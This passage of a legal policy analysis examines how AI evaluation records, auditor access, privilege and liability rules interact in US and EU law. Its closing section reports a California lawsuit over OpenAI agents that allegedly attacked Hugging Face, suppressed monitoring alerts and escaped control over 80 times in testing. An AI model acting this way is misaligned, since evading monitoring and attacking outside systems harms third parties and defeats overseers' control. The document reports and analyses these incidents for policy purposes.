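| What the report must say about them | Nothing specific; it must describe methods and the kind of information reviewed | The same | Any material limit on scope, access or information |
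| Supporting evidence | Developer may forbid the auditor to keep it | The same | Developer and IVO must each keep it for at least five years |

"Narrowly tailored" should mean that a restriction fits the secret it protects. A developer could require an IVO to read its training methods in a secure room, but would struggle to justify a ban on taking notes about who approved a release. A very large developer that broke the access rule could face a fine of up to $1 million a day, which would give it a reason to settle disputes over restrictions quickly.

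The duty to report restrictions may be even more useful, because it doesn't require a court case. If an IVO reported that it could not see the test logs, the Under Secretary could order another assessment, and customers might learn about the gap from the public version. Brundage and colleagues likewise want every audit report to list what the auditor could not examine and why, including any refusal of access.

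The IVO clause lets developers impose restrictions to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, but it doesn't mention public safety or cybersecurity. A developer that wanted to stop an IVO from copying answers about viruses would have to call them confidential business information, even though the main concern is that they could kill people. Congress could add public safety and cybersecurity to the permitted reasons and still require every restriction to be narrowly tailored.

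## Would disclosed evaluations be used against developers in court?

A confidentiality agreement can stop an auditor from sharing a developer's evaluations with a rival, but the auditor must still hand them over if a court orders it to. In discovery, each side in a US lawsuit can demand documents from outsiders as well as from its opponent. The law firm Cooley warns developers preparing for the Illinois audit that the audit's findings may become evidence in lawsuits and that a report could serve as a roadmap for regulators. Developers that fear this may do less testing or keep fewer written records.

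### What a written finding can prove

Someone who sues a company for negligence has to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused their injury. Courts ask what the company knew, or should have known, about the danger. Suppose a customer in the virus-test case later uses the model to help spread a virus, and 60 people fall seriously ill. The victims' lawyers would want the engineer's message about the score of 66, because it shows that someone warned the company before the release. They would still have to prove that the model's help made a difference.

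The message could also support punitive damages, which are added to the victim's compensation to punish the defendant. California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and malice includes a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. A company pays only if an officer, director or managing agent was personally involved or approved the conduct, so the outcome would depend largely on how senior the engineer's manager was.

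In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld punitive damages for a boy who was severely burned in a Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear collision. Ford's crash tests had shown the weakness, and there was evidence that managers knew of cheap fixes. The jury had awarded $125 million, which the trial judge cut to $3.5 million.

A developer can't escape a negligence claim by not testing, because a jury may decide that a careful company would have tested. But punitive damages give a company some reason not to test, because it is hard to prove conscious disregard of a danger that nobody measured. Test records can also help the defence. If a manager responded to a bad result by ordering a retest and delaying the release, the records could be the developer's best evidence that it took care.

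Lawyers already use AI companies' internal measurements against them in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence (Hendrix, 2025, *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). Seven later suits allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was psychologically manipulative (Business Standard, *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*).

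Florida makes a similar claim about ignored warnings in its suit against OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*). But it also claims strict liability (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). Under strict liability, a seller can owe compensation for a defective product however careful it was, so internal warnings matter less.

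### One finding in four places

Suppose an Illinois auditor discovers the exchange about the 66 months before the outbreak and reports that the company broke its own framework by releasing an untested version. If the state has also obtained the unredacted report, the finding exists in four places.

| Location | People suing the developer | State attorney general | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's file | Can demand it in discovery | Can subpoena it, often before suing | Has no right to it |
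| Auditor's papers | Can subpoena the auditor | Can subpoena the auditor | Has no right to them |
| Regulator's copy | Can subpoena the agency, which may resist | May already have it | Can request it, but officials can refuse |
| Published report | Can read everything the developer did not redact | The same | The same |

Claimants can usually get evaluations most easily from the developer's own files. US federal rules let them demand anything that is relevant, not privileged and proportionate to the case. The developer can't refuse just because a document contains trade secrets, though a judge can restrict access to the lawyers and their experts. Once the developer reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records.

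The auditor's papers matter most if the company's own copy has disappeared. The Illinois Act lets a developer forbid the auditor from keeping them, in which case a subpoena to the auditor would produce little.

Exemptions from public-records requests protect the regulator's copy from journalists and rivals, but they do not by themselves block discovery in a lawsuit. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held in *Friedman v. Bache* (1984) that a litigant may be able to obtain documents that an agency could withhold from the public. The exemption in the FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, covers only the federal Freedom of Information Act. State attorneys general could also sign up to receive IVO reports, and each state's records law would govern their copies.

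A legislature that wants to block discovery has to do so expressly. Congress did this for road safety, because states feared that the lists of dangerous junctions they compiled to get federal money would help people sue them. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), a man whose wife had died at a junction in Washington state sought the county's accident records. The Supreme Court upheld the protection for reports that officials had gathered for the federal programme, but the protection did not cover the same reports held by a sheriff who had collected them for police work. A similar AI law would stop claimants from getting the regulator's copy but let them demand the original test log.

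Claimants who obtain a document can't always show it to a jury. The engineer's message would probably be admissible, because US courts generally allow an employee's statements about her work as evidence against her employer. The auditor's report is an outsider's opinion, so the developer could object to it unless the auditor testified in court.

### Privilege and auditors

Attorney–client privilege lets someone withhold confidential communications with a lawyer made to get or give legal advice, even when they are relevant to the case. A related rule, work-product protection, covers documents that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. The developer could withhold its lawyer's advice about its score of 66, but it could not hide the score by telling a lawyer about it.

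Federal courts give auditors no such privilege of their own. In *United States v. Arthur Young & Co.* (1984), the tax authorities wanted an accounting firm's notes on how much extra tax its client, the oil company Amerada Hess, might owe. An appeals court had protected the notes, fearing that clients would otherwise be less candid with their auditors. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, calling the auditor a "public watchdog" and reasoning that responsible managers would not risk a critical audit opinion to hide a doubtful tax position. Under the Illinois Act, a developer that withheld documents would run a similar risk, since the auditor must describe what it reviewed.

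Companies can also be forced to disclose their own papers. Textron, a manufacturer, had its lawyers estimate its chances of losing tax disputes and showed the estimates to its auditor. In *United States v. Textron* (2009), the federal appeals court in Boston ruled 3–2 that the estimates were not protected as attorney work product, because the company needed them to prepare its accounts. A developer would face the same argument if a statute or its own framework required it to assess risk.

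The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., was more protective in *United States v. Deloitte* (2010). Dow Chemical had shared its lawyers' analysis of a possible tax case with Deloitte, its auditor. The court held that this did not give up work-product protection, because Deloitte was neither Dow's opponent nor likely to pass the material to one. The argument is weaker for AI auditors because an Illinois auditor's report goes to the Attorney General, who can sue the developer, and an IVO could refer violations to prosecutors. Attorney–client privilege is even easier to lose, since showing legal advice to any outsider, including an auditor, usually waives it.

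METR's agreement with Anthropic avoids the problem by excluding privileged documents. But a developer could then put lawyers in charge of its most sensitive tests and call the results privileged. Courts sometimes accept such claims. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., protected an internal fraud investigation at the defence contractor KBR from disclosure because obtaining legal advice was one of its significant purposes.

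Capital One failed with a similar argument in 2020. Customers were suing the bank over a data breach, and a federal court in Virginia ordered it to give them a security firm's report on what had gone wrong. Capital One's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court found that the bank would have needed a similar one anyway. The bank had also shared it with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant. Most routine safety tests of an AI model would resemble Capital One's report more than KBR's investigation.

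### Showing a document to the government

A company might want to show its legal advice to a regulator while keeping it from everyone else. Most federal appeals courts that have considered this idea, called selective waiver, have rejected it, though the appeals court in St. Louis accepted it in 1978.

The telephone company Qwest gave federal investigators about 220,000 pages of privileged documents under confidentiality agreements. When shareholders sued, the federal appeals court in Denver held in 2006 that Qwest had lost the privilege against them as well. The committee that drafts federal evidence rules soon considered letting companies share privileged documents with the government without losing the privilege against others. It left this protection, known as selective waiver, out of the rule that Congress adopted in 2008.

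Showing a privileged document to an outsider usually waives the privilege, but in 2006 Congress made an exception for documents that banks show their supervisors (12 U.S.C. § 1828(x)). The exception creates no new privilege, so claimants can still demand in discovery whatever they could before, including ordinary risk reports. It also lets examiners read legal advice that a bank might otherwise withhold.

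Congress or a state could copy this rule for AI. In the virus-test case, officials could read the lawyer's advice on whether the score of 66 made release too risky, and the claimants could still demand the score and the engineer's message. A federal law would offer firmer protection because federal courts need not follow state privilege rules when deciding federal claims.

### Does the fear of lawsuits change what companies write?

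Some companies have discouraged frank records. General Motors took more than a decade to recall cars with an ignition switch that could cut the engine and disable the airbags, and it later paid compensation for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, the lawyer GM hired to investigate, reported in 2014 that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. Training material also told staff to avoid words such as "defect".

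Other companies have stopped research. Victor DeNoble, a scientist at the cigarette maker Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company closed his laboratory in 1984, and in 1994 he told Congress that managers had worried about the results appearing in lawsuits. In 2025, current and former Meta employees alleged that the company's lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality. Meta denied suppressing research.

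These are good examples of the problem, but they don't show how common it is or that confidentiality would have led to safer products. GM's engineers could have fixed the switch without telling anyone outside the company.

In *Mandatory versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2012), the legal economists Polinsky and Shavell model companies that choose whether to study their products' dangers. If the law makes companies reveal whatever they learn, they may study less, because they can't keep quiet about bad results. This happens when companies are liable only for negligence, but not under strict liability, where a company pays for the harm regardless of what it knew.

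In the model, companies can choose not to do the research. A disclosure law can remove much of that choice by requiring tests as well as reports. The Under Secretary could require tests through the FRONTIER Act's minimum requirements for frameworks, whereas the Illinois Act largely leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Staff could still run a required test without trying hard to find danger, so an auditor would need to check how thorough they had been.

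Experience in medicine suggests that disclosure does not necessarily lead to more lawsuits. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation where the hospital was at fault. Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7.0 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits from 2.1 to 0.75. The study had no comparison group, and claims may have been falling elsewhere in the state. The hospitals also offered compensation, which an AI developer might not do.

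### Protecting self-criticism

The broadest proposed remedy is a privilege for self-critical analysis, which would let a company withhold its own safety reviews. A federal court in Washington recognised one in *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), when it refused to let a dead patient's family see the minutes of staff meetings about hospital care. Most federal appeals courts have since declined to adopt a general version. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), the appeals court in San Francisco ordered a shipping company to hand over records of routine safety meetings held before an accident. It reasoned that companies have many reasons to review safety even without a privilege, including avoiding accidents and lawsuits.

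Congress has created narrower protection for hospitals. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send its analysis of errors to a registered patient safety organisation, and claimants generally can't obtain that analysis, though they can still get the patient's medical records. Federal inspectors reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with such an organisation and that nearly all of these found it valuable. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether fewer patients were harmed.

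Florida's Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the privilege does not cover incident reports that state law requires hospitals to keep. An AI privilege with the same limit might protect little, because disclosure laws would require many of the records developers most want to withhold.

Since 1993, when Oregon passed the first such law, more than twenty states have given companies a privilege for their own environmental audits, immunity from some penalties, or both. The EPA has opposed audit privileges. To reward candour while keeping the evidence available, it instead reduces or waives the punitive part of a fine when a company promptly reports and corrects a violation it found itself.

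Evidence is mixed on whether state privilege and immunity laws work. A 1998 study by the National Conference of State Legislatures found no sign that they had led factories to audit or disclose more. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel examined about 17,000 plants covered by the federal Clean Air Act. Plants were more likely to report their own violations if the law gave them immunity, and also if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other action against them. These results favour combining reduced penalties with inspections over keeping audits secret.

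Privilege can help hide wrongdoing. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler found that the major US cigarette companies had used lawyers to direct scientific research and claimed privilege to conceal damaging results. A privilege for AI evaluations would tempt developers to do the same, and it would most disadvantage claimants harmed by a model that outsiders had never been able to test.

Aviation offers a precedent for protecting people who report problems. In 1975 the FAA invited pilots to report safety problems, but many hesitated to confess to the agency that could punish them, so NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976. NASA removes the names, and the FAA waives penalties for many accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days. NASA now receives around 100,000 reports a year. An AI law could similarly protect an engineer who reports a worrying evaluation result without protecting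 the company that ignored it.

Another option is to restrict how claimants use an investigator's conclusions. In a suit for damages over an air crash, claimants can't use the US National Transportation Safety Board's conclusion about the cause as evidence, though they can use its investigators' factual findings. Under a similar rule, a public body that reviewed AI incidents could publish its opinion without it becoming evidence in a suit for damages, and injured people could still use the body's factual findings.

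### What the AI laws do about liability

California's SB 813 gives developers a modest benefit for submitting to an audit. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the company was audited under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the article on Mondaq, which notes that the exact meaning is unclear. A court would probably treat the audit as some evidence of care, but a developer that cited it would invite questions about the findings. In the virus-test case, the company could hardly tell a jury that an auditor had examined its safety work and then withhold the page about the 66.

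An earlier version of SB 813 would have gone much further by giving developers a defence to some injury claims if a licensed body had certified the model. Developers would have had a strong reason to seek lenient certifiers, and the people injured by a badly certified model would have borne the harm. The final version avoids that danger but offers careful companies less protection.

The FRONTIER Act would protect IVOs but not developers. No one could sue an IVO over losses from a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless its wilful misconduct had caused death or serious physical injury. The definition of wilful misconduct comes from a law that shields makers of pandemic vaccines. A claimant would have to show that the IVO intentionally pursued a wrongful purpose, knew it had no justification, and disregarded an obvious risk that was very likely to outweigh any benefit. An IVO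 that followed the Act and its regulations could not be liable at all.

There is a reasonable case for some immunity. A nonprofit with a few dozen staff could not pay for a trillion-dollar disaster, and insurers might refuse to cover that risk, so few organisations might apply for a licence without protection. But this version protects even a grossly careless IVO. A hospital that lost its computer systems in an attack could not recover its financial losses from an IVO that had deliberately approved a dangerous model, because the exception covers only death and physical injury. Congress could instead cap an IVO's liability at a multiple of its fee, so that the IVO would still risk losing money.

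The immunity would not keep an IVO's papers out of court. The bill delays discovery in suits against the IVO until a judge has had a chance to dismiss them, but it doesn't stop someone suing the developer from subpoenaing the IVO. The bill also gives no immunity to the private firms that audit middle-tier developers for compliance.

Developers would remain liable under general state laws on negligence and consumer protection, which the bill expressly preserves. The bill's licensing rules encourage IVOs to put their criticisms in writing, and any of these could later be used in a lawsuit against the developer. But if the developer had acted on the criticisms, the written record would be good evidence that it took care.

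The FRONTIER Act has no clause on legal privilege, and the Illinois Act grants auditors access without mentioning it. None of the California expert panel's recommendations listed by CalMatters addresses liability or privilege either. Cooley advises companies to review the role of privilege before their first audit. A developer that must hand over a privileged document can argue that it did not waive privilege voluntarily, but a court may be less sympathetic if the developer never objected.

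European law is moving towards more disclosure in court. A revised EU directive on product liability covers software, including AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court must presume the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise, so a developer could no longer gain much by withholding its tests. Judges must still protect trade secrets.

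### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. It was the first suit by a state over these cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state claims that OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about the safety of its testing, and created a public nuisance. No court has ruled on either claim.

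OpenAI's knowledge of the risks is central to the case. Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the state also points to the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks over nearly a decade.

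The complaint relies on published reviews. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the complaint draws on sources including OpenAI's own disclosures. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites the company's October report that agents used internally could suppress monitoring alerts, and a later research paper that found more capable models harder to supervise. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) gives a figure of about 700 attacking agents, which matches the finding of the outside investigators OpenAI had invited.

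But one of the most damaging figures was not public. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, that is more than the company had disclosed or outside researchers had found. The figure is OpenAI's own count of these incidents, not a count of confirmed attacks on other organisations.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the start of October (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). The subpoena let him demand documents before filing a lawsuit. He now accuses the company of obstruction. The complaint describes its replies as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted communications, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta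 Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times.

Discovery may produce much more. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, that the suit could lead to "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". A settlement before trial could prevent that. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the incident. The materials listed in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) include internal reviews and investigations of the attack, and past evaluations that prompted models to attempt advanced attacks.

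California wants a court order requiring safer testing, the return of any profits from unlawful conduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named OpenAI defendants. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once, the penalties would total only $400,000 across both defendants. The court could instead count misleading statements to the public. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties calculated that way against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of surgical mesh.

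The suit gives other developers some reason to publish less. Without the published research paper on supervision, the state would have had one less document to quote. But silence might not have kept the incidents secret, since Reuters notes that outside researchers had discovered some of them before the companies disclosed them. Much of the complaint also concerns OpenAI's reassuring statements about its controls, and franker reporting would have made those statements harder to attack. In its defence, OpenAI cites the same technical and independent reports as proof that it responded openly.

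In September OpenAI had promised to err on the side of disclosing rogue behaviour by its models "even when significance is uncertain". If it starts to report fewer incidents, or to describe them more vaguely, while the case continues, that would support the argument that lawsuits discourage candour. The cause would be hard to confirm, however, because its lawyers' advice would be privileged.
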